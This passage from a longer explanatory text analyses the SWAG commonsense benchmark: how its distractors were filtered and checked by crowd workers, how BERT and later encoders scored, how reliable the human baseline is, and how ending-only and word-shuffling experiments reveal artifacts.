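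Zellers and colleagues deliberately took the cautious approach of filtering only on style. An ending can therefore stay in the dataset if its wording resembles a caption, even if the event is unlikely in any context, such as their example of riding a horse using a hose. One could count such an ending as an artifact, because a program can reject it without reading the context. Rejecting it takes some everyday knowledge of hoses and horses, but not the inference from context to ending that SWAG is supposed to test.

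A stronger filter would have removed more cues, but it could also have removed good questions. A filter model with a person's everyday knowledge would easily reject the ending with the hose and replace it, then keep replacing endings until the wrong ones were as plausible as the found ending. The test would then be impossible for people as well as for that model.

Experiments on other datasets suggest that this is a practical problem. Le Bras and colleagues studied AFLite, a filtering method that needs no generator. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of an existing dataset, calculates how often they get each item right when it was not in their training data, and removes the most predictable items. With a filter based on ESIM, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 78.9% and human accuracy from 88.1% to 82.3%. With a filter based on RoBERTa itself, they fell to 62.6%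 and 77.8% respectively. Le Bras and colleagues note that the filter may remove items that are merely easy along with those that contain artifacts. Having less training data explains little of RoBERTa's decline, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset the same size as the most strictly filtered one.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite with 18 different filter models to the evaluation questions of four datasets, not including SWAG. Stronger filters generally made the questions harder for all the models they tested. On MultiNLI, which is similar to SNLI but covers more genres of text, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of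 filter, and a model did especially badly when the filter was based on the same pretrained network. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed, so some items are hard for a model because the right answer is doubtful.

The results for AFLite carry over to SWAG only in part, because AFLite discards whole questions, while SWAG's algorithm keeps the context and searches for better distractors. In both methods, which cues disappear depends on the filter. SWAG's filter contained no pretrained encoder, so its near-chance accuracy is weak evidence of how well BERT would do. When Zellers and colleagues later used BERT as the filter model on endings from SWAG's generator, its accuracy never fell below roughly 75%.

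Le Bras and colleagues warn that a model trained on machine-written distractors can learn to distinguish machine text from human text. SWAG's filter models were trained to do exactly this. Their labels recorded whether an ending was "found" or "generated", not how likely it was, so the algorithm could not separate clumsy endings from false ones or detect generated endings that were perfectly reasonable. The researchers needed people to make those judgments.

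### What the crowd workers did

Zellers and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each context, a worker read six endings, the real one and five of the nine distractors. The worker had to imagine watching a video clip whose caption was missing its last phrase, then choose the best and second-best endings. The worker also labelled each ending "likely" if it completed the caption reasonably, "unlikely" if it sounded ridiculous or impossible, and "gibberish" if its errors were so serious that it did not feel like a valid English sentence.

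In the example in the instructions, someone sits on a fence and talks to the camera while pointing out horses. In the best ending, the person "is shown riding a horse". Standing in front of a podium is second best and still likely, riding a horse using a hose is unlikely, and ", the horse in a plaza field" is gibberish.

| Workers' judgment | Generated endings | Found endings |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 9.3% | 53.5% |
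| Second best | 15.9% | 20.2% |
| Neither | 74.8% | 26.3% |
| Likely | 33.3% | 80.3% |
| Unlikely | 57.5% | 19.0% |
| Gibberish | 9.1% | 0.7% |

The found ending was among the worker's top two 73.7% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People could therefore usually recognize it as a good continuation, even though the filter models could hardly distinguish it from the distractors. But in 46.5% of cases, the worker preferred one of the five generated endings, and workers judged a third of all generated endings to be likely.

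When the found ending made the top two, it became the gold ending. The researchers then removed any gibberish and the generated ending that was also in the top two, which left at most four distractors. Each question needed three, but about 62% of the examples had a fourth. For those, the researchers set aside the distractor that workers had rated most likely. They published it with the training data but did not train on it.

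Zellers and colleagues often revised items that failed the check and asked for a new judgment. They replaced gibberish endings, and generated endings that had outranked the found one, with others from the nine. This saved many contexts, but passing on a later attempt is weaker evidence that the found ending stands out, because it was tried against more than one set of competitors.

### How far the workers agreed

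Zellers and colleagues describe the agreement between workers as high. Two workers agreed 72% of the time on whether an ending was best, second best or neither. Chance agreement would be 50%, because most endings are neither best nor second best. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43. Workers agreed 64% of the time on whether an ending was likely, unlikely or gibberish, with an alpha of 0.39.

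The researchers also report that workers agreed 79% of the time on a simpler question, whether an ending belonged in the top two, which decided whether an item passed. Random choices would agree about 56% of the time. The workers clearly shared some basis for their judgments, but they differed on many endings, so a different worker would have produced somewhat different questions.

After about 1,000 examples, Zellers and colleagues decided that workers agreed often enough to use only one for each of the remaining 112,000, checking from time to time that workers still preferred the found endings. The dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents per example, and workers earned a median of $8.57 an hour. Having three workers judge every item would have roughly tripled the cost but caught more mistakes.

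The researchers relied on screening instead. Only candidates who scored best on a test with detailed instructions could do the main task. Workers lost access if they put the found ending in the top two less than 55% of the time over ten or more tasks, and those with high accuracy received small bonuses. These are sensible precautions against random clicking, but they also reward agreement with the captions. A careful worker who often found the real continuation surprising would have looked inaccurate. The 73.7% therefore comes from a selected group who had a reason to guess what the caption said, and an unselected group might have chosen the found ending less often.

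### False distractors and returning cues

The check was necessary because filtering tends to collect generated endings that are as good as the found one. A sensible, well-written ending is hard for a filter model to reject, so once it is among the nine, it is likely to stay there. If it then became a distractor, a program that reasonably chose it would be marked wrong. Discarding the generated ending that a worker placed in the top two removes the most obvious cases.

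An ending that the worker called likely could still become a distractor if it ranked third or lower. The percentages in the table imply that this was fairly common. Even if workers called every generated ending in the top two likely, they must have said the same of at least one in ten of the others. In one published question, a girl is going across a set of monkey bars. In the gold ending, she reaches the end and stands on a wooden plank. In one of the distractors, she "jumps up and does a back flip", which would be surprising but not absurd. Such a question is fair as long as people agree that the gold ending is better, but for most questions that judgment came from one worker.

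The check may also have reintroduced cues that help a model spot the wrong endings. The ensemble's near-chance accuracy applies to the distractors before workers checked them. Workers then removed the generated endings that read most like real captions, which were probably among the best at misleading a filter model, and the found endings that seemed odd. Both changes could widen the difference between human and machine writing that the filtering had narrowed. Removing gibberish has the opposite effect, since a program can easily reject an ungrammatical ending.

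Zellers and colleagues tested for one such cue, length. A rule that always picks the shortest ending scored 27.0% on the test set, only two points above chance, so the workers' choices had not made length a useful clue. The word-counting classifier fastText scored 29.0%. These results make it unlikely that the check restored simple cues on a large scale, but they don't rule out subtler cues that a stronger model could use.

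HellaSwag provides some indirect evidence. Zellers and colleagues used BERT as the filter and then had workers check the endings in several rounds. BERT's accuracy rose as the checking went on. Cues that filtering had removed may have returned, since workers kept replacing the most realistic machine-written endings. The questions may also have improved, since a model with some everyday knowledge would do better once the wrong endings that should have counted as right were gone.

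## How models and people scored

In October 2018, two months after SWAG came out, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported a score of 86.3% on the SWAG test set. That was 27.1 points above ESIM+ELMo, the best program that Zellers and colleagues had tried. Devlin and colleagues pretrained a general-purpose network, adapted it to eleven language tasks, including SWAG, with very small additions, and set a new record on each.

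### How BERT answers a question

BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a list of 30,000, and represents each token as a vector. It is a Transformer, a type of network built in layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of all the others, so the vector for "pan" can depend on "egg batter" in the previous sentence. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

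For each SWAG question, BERT processes four sequences, one for each ending. A sequence consists of a special opening marker, the first sentence, a separator, and the second sentence completed with that ending. The last layer's vector for the opening marker, written Cᵢ for ending i, serves as a summary of the sequence. In BERT-large, it has 1,024 numbers.

Fine-tuning adds one more vector of the same length, w. The score of an ending is the dot product of w and Cᵢ, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. A softmax then turns the four scores into probabilities:

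sᵢ = w · Cᵢ

pᵢ = e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + e^s₄)

*Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reprints a SWAG question that begins "Someone unlocks the door and they go in. Someone". The endings in the table are real, but the vectors are invented and have three numbers instead of 1,024, and w is (2, −1, 0.5).

| Ending | Cᵢ | Score | Probability |
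|---|---|---|---|
| leads the way in (gold) | (0.9, −0.4, 0.6) | 2.5 | 65.9% |
| opens the door and walks out | (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) | 1.5 | 24.2% |
| walks out of the driveway | (0.2, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| walks next to someone and sits on a pew | (0.1, 0.5, −0.4) | −0.5 | 3.3% |

The first score is 2 × 0.9 + (−1) × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.5. It is the highest, so the model answers correctly.

BERT scores each ending without access to the other three. A person can compare two endings directly, but the softmax compares BERT's scores only after the network has computed them. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so lowering all four by ten points would leave the probabilities unchanged. A model can therefore assign a very high probability to one ending even when all four are silly.

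### What fine-tuning changes

During fine-tuning, the usual loss for a question is −ln p, where p is the probability of the gold ending. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.659, or about 0.42, and it would be zero if the gold ending had a probability of 1. Each training step pushes an ending's score by an amount that depends on the gap between its probability and its target, which is 1 for the gold ending and 0 for the others. The gold ending's score gets an upward push of 0.341, and "opens the door and walks out" gets a downward push of 0.242. The two least likely endings get downward pushes of only 0.066 and 0.033. Training therefore lowers a distractor's score more when the model gives that distractor a higher probability.

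Devlin and colleagues went through the 73,546 training questions three times, 16 at a time, making about 13,800 adjustments to the network. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was 0.00002. Starting from the pretrained network, any result in *BERT* takes at most an hour to reproduce on one of Google's specialized processors. Pretraining is much slower. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that pretraining its encoder, which is about the same size as BERT-large, took about 20 days on 96 graphics processors.

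The vector w is tiny compared with the rest of the network, but fine-tuning adjusts all 340 million parameters, so BERT can also learn new things about captions and the distractors. The small size of w therefore doesn't show that BERT could already answer SWAG questions and needed w only to output the answers.

Part of BERT's pretraining was similar to SWAG. Besides filling in missing words, BERT had to decide whether one passage followed another in the original document or came from a random place in the corpus. It was right 97% to 98% of the time, using the same opening-marker vector that later produces the SWAG scores. This training may have given BERT a head start, although a random passage usually changes the subject, while SWAG's distractors mostly stay on topic. It can't have been essential, because RoBERTa scores higher without it.

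### Scores from 2018 to 2021

The table below lists the main results. The first three come from Zellers and colleagues, and the GPT and BERT scores come from Devlin and colleagues. *DeBERTa* reports the scores for RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large, and *DeBERTaV3* (2021) reports the last two. "Validation" marks scores on the public validation questions, which many papers call the development set.

| Year | Model | Accuracy | Questions | What was new |
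|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | fastText | about 29% | Test | Simple baseline that counts words and short phrases |
| 2018 | ESIM+GloVe | 52.7% | Test | Compares the two sentences; one fixed vector per word |
| 2018 | ESIM+ELMo | 59.2% | Test | Word vectors that depend on the sentence, from a frozen pretrained model |
| 2018 | OpenAI GPT | 78.0% | Test | Fine-tuning of a whole pretrained Transformer |
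| 2018 | BERT-base | 81.6% | Validation | Same size as GPT, but uses the words on both sides |
| 2018 | BERT-large | 86.3% | Test | Three times as many parameters |
| 2019 | RoBERTa-large | 89.9% | Validation | BERT's design with much more pretraining text |
| 2020 | DeBERTa-large | 90.8% | Validation | Separate vectors for a word's content and its position |
| 2021 | DeBERTa-1.5B | 92.3% | Validation | 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters |
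| 2021 | DeBERTaV3-large | 93.4% | Validation | Pretraining on spotting replaced words |

Validation scores can be slightly too high, because researchers may use the same questions to choose their settings. The effect seems small on SWAG. BERT-large scored 86.6% on the validation questions and 86.3% on the test questions, and ESIM+ELMo scored 59.1% and 59.2%. Confusing validation scores with test scores is a bigger problem. Papers With Code 2's *Common Sense Reasoning on SWAG*, a ranking based on an archive of published results, lists the scores of RoBERTa and DeBERTa-large as test scores, while the paper *DeBERTa* labels both as development (validation) scores.

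With about 20,000 questions, a score near 90% has a margin of error of only about 0.4 percentage points from the choice of questions. The 0.9-point gap between RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large is probably too large to come from that alone, but scores can also vary between fine-tuning runs of the same model. Devlin and colleagues found fine-tuning BERT-large unstable on some small datasets, so they restarted it several times on those. SWAG's training set is much larger, so instability should be less of a concern.

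### From frozen features to tuning the whole network

Apart from the improvement over the simple fastText baseline, the biggest gain in the table is the 18.8 points from ESIM+ELMo to GPT. ESIM+ELMo uses ELMo's word vectors as fixed features and trains only the separate ESIM network on the SWAG questions. OpenAI pretrained GPT, a Transformer, to predict the next word in books. Fine-tuning adjusts the entire Transformer for the task, adding almost no separate network.

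The 18.8-point jump may not all come from fine-tuning, because GPT also had a different design from ELMo and different pretraining. Devlin and colleagues isolated the effect of freezing on a task where the model has to find the names of people, places and organizations in a text. BERT-base scored 96.4 when they tuned the whole network and 96.1 when they froze it and trained a smaller network on its vectors. This small difference is another reason not to attribute the whole jump to fine-tuning, though freezing may matter more on SWAG, where the answer depends on how two sentences fit together.

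The results from before GPT also show that better word vectors helped only with the right network. Zellers and colleagues raised ESIM's score by 6.5 points when they replaced GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, with ELMo. The same change didn't help another inference model, Decomposable Attention, which scored 47.6% with GloVe and 47.3% with ELMo. They also tried Numberbatch, a set of word vectors adjusted to reflect the facts in ConceptNet. ESIM's score fell from 52.7% with GloVe to 46.4%, and Decomposable Attention gained less than half a point, which suggests that missing everyday facts were not the main obstacle.

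BERT-base is the same size as GPT and has nearly the same design. The main difference is that GPT computes a word's vector only from the words before it, whereas BERT also uses the words after it. BERT-base scored 3.6 points higher on SWAG, though this compares a validation score with a test score, and BERT was also pretrained on Wikipedia. In a more controlled comparison on MultiNLI, Devlin and colleagues pretrained two versions of BERT-base on the same data, without training either to judge whether one passage follows another. The version that used words on both sides scored 83.9%, and the left-to-right version scored 82.1%. Size had a larger effect on SWAG, where BERT-large scored five points higher than BERT-base on the validation questions.

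RoBERTa-large has the same design as BERT-large, but its developers trained it on 160 gigabytes of text, in larger batches and with different gaps each time. DeBERTa-large scored 0.9 points higher than RoBERTa-large with about half as much text and half as many training examples, so more data can't explain that gain. DeBERTa's developers changed how the network handles word order. BERT adds information about a word's position to the vector for its meaning, whereas DeBERTa keeps two vectors and computes separately how the content and the relative positions of two words affect each other.

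DeBERTaV3-large improved on DeBERTa-large by another 2.6 points, getting 28% fewer questions wrong. Its pretraining used two networks. One fills gaps in a text, often with a plausible but wrong word, and the other learns to identify which words differ from the original. Only the second network is fine-tuned. *DeBERTaV3* conjectures that the gains on SWAG and on RACE, a set of reading questions from school exams, reflect better reasoning and commonsense knowledge.

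Pretraining the newer model to detect words inserted by a machine may also have raised its SWAG score by making it better at spotting the machine-written distractors. The 2.4-point gain on RACE suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because RACE's questions come from exams, not a text generator. The newer model also had twice as much pretraining text, and *DeBERTaV3* tests the new pretraining method separately only on other tasks, such as MultiNLI, where it raised a smaller DeBERTa from 86.3% to 88.8%. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain on SWAG comes from knowledge and how much from detecting machine text.

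### Scoring without training on SWAG

A language model can also take the test without seeing any of the 73,546 training questions. In zero-shot scoring, researchers use the model's own word probabilities to rank the endings. Zhou and colleagues joined the context to each ending and computed a score for the resulting text S, which has n words:

Score(S) = (1/n) × Σₖ log P(wₖ | contextₖ)

Here wₖ is the k-th word. For a left-to-right model such as GPT, contextₖ is all the words before it. For BERT, it is all the other words, so the researchers mask one word at a time and use the model to calculate the probability of the original word in that place. The text with the highest score is the model's answer.

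Dividing by n keeps the method from favouring short endings. Suppose a model gives each word of a four-word ending a probability of 1/4 and each word of an eight-word ending a probability of 1/3. Multiplying the probabilities gives 1 in 256 for the short ending and 1 in 6,561 for the long one, so the short ending scores higher even though each of its words is less probable. The long ending scores higher when the method uses the average per word.

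For a left-to-right model, this score is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so the model chooses the text with the lowest perplexity. SWAG's filter also used the generator's perplexities, so the generator would probably do badly at zero-shot scoring on SWAG. But the filtering did not protect the questions against scoring by other, better language models.

| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned on SWAG |
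|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| BERT-base | 63.1% | 81.6% |
| BERT-large | 68.3% | 86.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 76.1% | 89.9% |

Even the lowest of these zero-shot scores is slightly higher than the 59.2% that ESIM+ELMo reached after training on tens of thousands of SWAG questions. The models must have learned something useful in pretraining, since they had not yet been trained on SWAG. Fine-tuning added between 14 and 19 points. Some of that gain may come from learning the style of the captions and distractors, and some from learning to apply existing knowledge to this kind of question.

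Zhou and colleagues interpret above-chance scores as a sign that the models have some common sense. After comparing nine models on seven kinds of task, they also concluded that models do better when they have more training text and use the context on both sides of a word. On SWAG, BERT-large scored 68.3% and the similarly sized GPT2-medium 59.7%, although BERT-large had less pretraining text. Contrary to the pattern, GPT2-base scored 52.2%, eight points below the older GPT, although it is about the same size and was trained on far more text. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT2-base was too small to absorb so many web pages. Another possibility is that GPT benefited from being trained on books, because fiction, like SWAG's movie captions, often describes people opening doors and looking at each other.

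A high zero-shot score can reflect a model's sense of good English as well as its everyday knowledge, because a good language model gives low probability to both impossible events and clumsy wording, and SWAG's distractors contain both. Zhou and colleagues estimated how many steps of reasoning the questions in each of their test sets required and found that models generally did worse on the sets that required more. SWAG and HellaSwag did not follow this trend, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models may be better at reasoning about time. The SWAG scores could also be higher than the number of steps would predict because some distractors are easy to reject without reasoning.

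The method can also underestimate a model. An obviously right ending may contain a rare word, such as "kennel", that lowers its average. The model may have the knowledge needed to answer, but the score also reflects how common the words are.

### How well people did

Every comparison between these models and people on SWAG relies on one small experiment, in which Zellers and colleagues had five Mechanical Turk workers answer the same 100 questions. The workers' majority vote scored 88%, and Zellers, the study's first author, scored 85% as an "expert". The score given for one worker is 82.8%, which is presumably the average of the five (414 correct answers out of 500), because no individual can score 82.8% on 100 questions.

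A sample of 100 leaves a lot of room for luck. If p is the observed share of correct answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives a 95% confidence interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The majority vote of five workers scored 88% on 100 questions, which gives a confidence interval of 80.2% to 93.0%. If five such workers had answered all of SWAG's questions, their majority vote could plausibly have scored anywhere in that range. The interval for the expert's 85% is 76.7% to 90.7%, so we can't tell whether the expert was really worse than the workers' majority vote.

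BERT-large scored 86.3%, which is fair to call "near human" if that means within several points. The observed score for a majority of five workers was 88%, but the true figure could be as low as 80.2% or as high as 93.0%. BERT-large closed 94% of the gap between ESIM+ELMo and the observed human score. If the true figure were 93.0%, BERT-large would have closed only 80% of the gap and would still be nearly seven points behind. If it were 80.2%, BERT-large would be about six points ahead of people.

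Most of the later scores are not strong enough evidence to call a model "above human". RoBERTa-large, DeBERTa-large and DeBERTa-1.5B all scored above 88%, but within the interval around the workers' score. DeBERTaV3-large scored 93.4%, which is 0.4 points above the interval. That is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that it did better than the workers would have done. Having the same workers answer 1,000 questions would have narrowed the interval to about two points on either side and settled most of these cases.

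Whether BERT-large outperformed people depends on which human score is used. It scored higher than the average worker and the expert, but lower than the majority vote. A majority vote is hard for a single model to beat because it cancels out many individual mistakes. It may therefore be better for estimating what careful readers agree on than for estimating how one person would do on the test.

The vote should have corrected more mistakes than it did. If each worker had an 82.8% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of the others, at least three of the five would have been right about 96% of the time. The actual figure of 88% implies that the workers tended to miss the same questions. Those questions may have been hard, or their gold endings may have been no better than one of the distractors. The expert's 15 mistakes also suggest that some questions were hard or flawed,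 since the expert had helped to design the dataset and presumably had the everyday knowledge needed to answer them.

Zellers and colleagues were more optimistic. Because five untrained workers did better than the expert, they thought the highest achievable score was probably above 88%. Later models did agree with the answer key more often than that. But a model can agree with the key more often than people do without knowing more about the world. It is fine-tuned on tens of thousands of examples of what captioners wrote next and which endings were marked wrong. If two endings are equally sensible, a person has to guess, while a model may have learned which one sounds more like a caption.

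### SWAG in 2025 and 2026

The scores in the main table are dated. Fine-tuned encoders such as BERT and DeBERTa were among the strongest systems for tests of this kind until about 2021, but the best-known models of 2026 are general-purpose language models used without fine-tuning for each task. Public rankings of SWAG results are incomplete even for encoders. The table in NLP-progress' *Common sense* stops at BERT-large, and Papers With Code 2 lists DeBERTa-large at the top but omits the two higher scores from 2021.

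SWAG is still used in teaching. Hugging Face's *Multiple choice*, a guide for programmers, uses it as the worked example for fine-tuning BERT to choose among several answers. The dataset suits this purpose well because it is large and easy to download, and the method takes only a few steps to explain.

On SWAG's web page, Zellers and colleagues refer researchers to HellaSwag, which they describe as "an even harder dataset". Recent evaluations of small language models use HellaSwag. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with HellaSwag among the four for commonsense reasoning. *HobbyLM* (2026), which presents a family of models built on a hobby budget, includes HellaSwag in its main set of six benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* examines four commonsense tests that it treats as widely used: HellaSwag, WinoGrande,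 Social IQA and Physical IQA. None of these three selections includes SWAG, but they are only examples, and SWAG scores may still appear elsewhere, for instance in comparisons of fine-tuning methods.

All three score answers zero-shot by word probabilities, but not all in the same way. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* corrects for length. *HobbyLM* uses normalized accuracy on the tasks that define it and plain accuracy on the others. Software differences also matter a little. To check its scoring program, *HobbyLM* re-evaluated two existing models and got averages of 42.23 and 52.75, compared with published figures of 42.36 and 52.99.

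Anyone reporting a SWAG score for a new model would have to specify the method carefully, since BERT-large scores 68% without fine-tuning on the training questions and 86% with it. A chat model could take the test another way, by receiving all four endings at once and naming the best. It could then compare the endings directly, which neither zero-shot scoring nor BERT's fine-tuning method allows.

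Getting an official SWAG test score may no longer be possible, because it requires a working leaderboard. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced that it would archive its leaderboards in mid-May 2025 and accept no new submissions. SWAG's leaderboard was probably among them, since two of SWAG's four creators worked at Ai2. If so, new models can be scored only on the 20,006 validation questions. The answers to these have been online since 2018, and a language model trained on web text may already have seen some of them.

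## Choosing the right ending without the context

Here are three of the four endings from a SWAG question whose second sentence begins with "The dog":

- (a) washes her face with the shampoo.
- (b) is placed in the kennel next to a woman's feet.
- (c) walks into frame and walks towards the dog.

A reader can find the answer, (b), without the first sentence, in which a woman blow-dries the dog, by ruling out the other three endings. Dogs don't wash their faces with shampoo, it would be odd to write that the dog walks towards the dog, and the fourth ending, about an attempt to cut somebody's face, is too garbled to follow.

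If many SWAG questions are like this one, BERT's near-human score is weaker evidence of everyday knowledge than it seems. Researchers check this with an ending-only test, in which a model sees the four endings but not the context. Without the context, the model cannot work out what happens next, so any accuracy above the 25% expected by chance must come from the endings. Gururangan and colleagues had earlier tested SNLI in the same way by hiding the premise. Most versions of the test on SWAG hide only the first sentence and still show the subject of the second, here "The dog".

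### Scores without the first sentence

Zellers and colleagues ran the test themselves when they made SWAG and hid the subject as well. Their best ending-only model, an LSTM network that used ELMo's word vectors, scored 42.9% on the test set, even though filtering had brought the filter models close to chance. The same network scored 50.6% with the whole context. The ending-only score did not look alarming at the time because it was less than half the human score of 88%.

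Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, pointed out that people had written SWAG's right endings and a program had written the wrong ones, so a model could score well by telling the two kinds of text apart. BERT scored 80.9% with the context and 70.0% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone. They concluded that SWAG may not be well suited to testing common sense, but they took the 10.9 points that the context added as a sign that BERT had some understanding of the situations.

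In *HellaSwag*, Zellers and colleagues reported a similar result for the larger version of BERT, which scored 86.7% with the first sentence and 74.8% without it. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment independently in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* and got 85.4% and 74.9%.

In all these experiments, the models learned from SWAG's training questions. Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*, used RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning and ranked the endings by its word probabilities. It scored 72.5% with the first sentence and 60.6% without it.

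The last column of the table shows how much of each model's gain over chance remains without the context. For BERT-large, this is (74.8 − 25) / (86.7 − 25), or 80.7%.

| Model | Without the context | With the context | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM+ELMo, subject also hidden | 42.9% | 50.6% | 69.9% |
| BERT | 70.0% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| BERT-large | 74.8% | 86.7% | 80.7% |
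| RoBERTa-large, not fine-tuned | 60.6% | 72.5% | 74.9% |

A model with a low ending-only score may have missed clues that a stronger model would find. Given the whole second sentence, including its subject, the word-counting program fastText scored 29.2% on the validation questions, LSTM+ELMo 47.4% and BERT-large 74.8%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) therefore treats ending-only scores as a lower bound on the share of questions that a model can solve without the context. It reports a score of 87% for an ending-only model on HellaSwag.

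### What the remaining share does not prove

These results don't show that BERT ignores the context 80% of the time, because many questions have both a sensible first sentence and a giveaway in the endings, and a model that sees everything could use either. BERT-large answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with the first sentence and 74.8% without it, so it must have answered at least 61.5% correctly in both conditions. The first sentence made the difference between a wrong and a right answer on between 11.9% and 25.2% of the questions.

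Comparing the two conditions is also a problem because they involve different models, one trained on part of the input and the other on all of it, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. The partial-input model's score therefore shows which clues the dataset contains, but not whether the full-input model uses them.

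Sugawara and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training BERT-large on complete questions and removing the first sentence only when they tested it. The model still scored 71.7%, so it had learned to recognize many right endings without the context, even though the context was available throughout training. This method has a drawback too, because the model is tested on a kind of input it did not see in training. When the researchers blanked out everything in the first sentence except function words such as "the" and "into", the score was 68.9%. That is lower than with no first sentence, so the blanks must have confused the model. Some of the drop to 71.7% could also come from confusion.

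Experiments on entailment show that a model can learn to use the context even when it could often answer correctly without it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, selected SNLI items that a simple model or a model without the premise had answered correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. One hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she walks the ox in a green field, and in the new one she rides it through the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment.

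A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI questions labelled about 73% of the rewritten items correctly. It must have used the premise, because the hypothesis was unchanged and still suggested the old label. It got only 42% right when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high score without the context suggests that models might ignore the context when they are given it, but does not prove that they do.

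Elazar and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion after testing models on ten datasets. They replaced one part of the input, such as the premise, with the same part of a random other item and checked whether the model changed its answer. The models' reliance on the remaining part varied, mainly with the dataset. GPT-3 became less sensitive to the swap when it received more worked examples, although its accuracy went up. SWAG was not among the ten datasets, and the test would need changes to work on it, because the test relies on a label such as "neutral" for unrelated sentences and SWAG has no "none of these" option.

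### Shuffling the words

Zellers and colleagues also shuffled the words of each ending, then trained and tested BERT-large on the result. Shuffling removes the grammar and the information about who does what to whom, but keeps the words themselves.

| BERT-large | Endings in normal order | Endings shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| With the first sentence | 86.7% | less than 10 points lower |
| Without the first sentence | 74.8% | 60.4% |

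BERT-large scored 60.4% when given only the endings, with their words shuffled. This is slightly higher than the 59.2% that ESIM+ELMo, the best model in the original study, reached with complete questions. It is also 35.4 points above chance, more than half of the 61.7 points that BERT-large gained over chance with complete questions.

BERT was probably sensitive to which words appear together. It evidently did more than count words typical of generated endings, since fastText does that and scored near chance. A real caption about cooking tends to contain words related to cooking, while a generated one may mention both dough and kites. Recognizing this mismatch could involve a little everyday knowledge, or only statistics about which words usually occur in the same sentence.

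In the table, the value of the context also depends on the word order of the endings. The first sentence added 11.9 points when the words were in normal order, but more than 16 when they were shuffled. BERT seems to have partly made up for the scrambled grammar by checking which ending had the right words for the scene. Zellers and colleagues call this "lexical reasoning", meaning that the model mostly matches words in the context with words in the ending.

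Sugawara and colleagues instead shuffled the words of the first sentence and left the endings alone. BERT-large's score fell from 85.4% to 78.6%, but it recovered to 83.6% when they shuffled the training questions in the same way. Word order in the first sentence therefore added at most about two points once the model had trained without it. For most SWAG questions, the model apparently doesn't need the first sentence to show who is doing what to whom.

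BERT may have worked out the original order of some sentences, since SWAG's first sentences average only about 13 words and many have just one sensible arrangement. People can do this too, but perhaps not often enough to explain BERT's scores. Sugawara and colleagues compared people with the model on 20 questions from RACE, a set of school reading exams, after shuffling the passages. They judged 30% of the questions solvable by a person, while BERT-large answered 75% correctly. They suspect the model was using patterns in the answers that people don't notice. RACE passages are much longer than SWAG's sentences, so the comparison is only suggestive.

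### The generator as the source of the clues

An LSTM wrote SWAG's distractors, and Trichelair and colleagues noticed that they often repeat words and have other signs of machine writing. One distractor quoted earlier has a man looking "at a mirror in the mirror". SWAG's filter models were supposed to remove endings with telltale wording, but these models were small, so the remaining clues could have been due to the filter, the generator or both.

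Zellers and colleagues ran adversarial filtering again with BERT-large as the filter model, on two sets of endings for the ActivityNet captions. BERT-large's accuracy settled at about 75% on endings from SWAG's own generator, but fell below 30% on endings from GPT, which they had trained further on captions.

Even with a large supply of LSTM endings to choose from, the filter didn't find enough that BERT misclassified, so a stronger filter alone would not have fixed SWAG. A better generator alone would probably not have fixed it either, because when the researchers used GPT to continue how-to articles, filtering with SWAG's original ensemble lowered BERT-large's accuracy only slightly.

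The 75% here and the 74.8% from the ending-only test are close by coincidence. BERT-large received the context during filtering, so its accuracy could reflect knowledge of the situation as well as clues in the wording. The GPT endings may also have been harder partly because more of them were reasonable. Before crowd workers checked the questions, people chose the right ending for only 60% of the GPT questions. But BERT-large chose correctly on 25.5% of the same kind of question, so people could still reject many endings that the model could not.

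Sugawara and colleagues suggested another cause. SWAG's generator was trained on BookCorpus, which was also part of BERT's pretraining text, and they suspected that this overlap gave BERT an unfair advantage. Their ending-only result is compatible with this idea but doesn't test it, since clues in the endings would produce the same score whatever their origin. The filtering experiment counts against the idea, because GPT was also trained on BookCorpus, yet BERT-large could hardly tell GPT's filtered endings from real ones.

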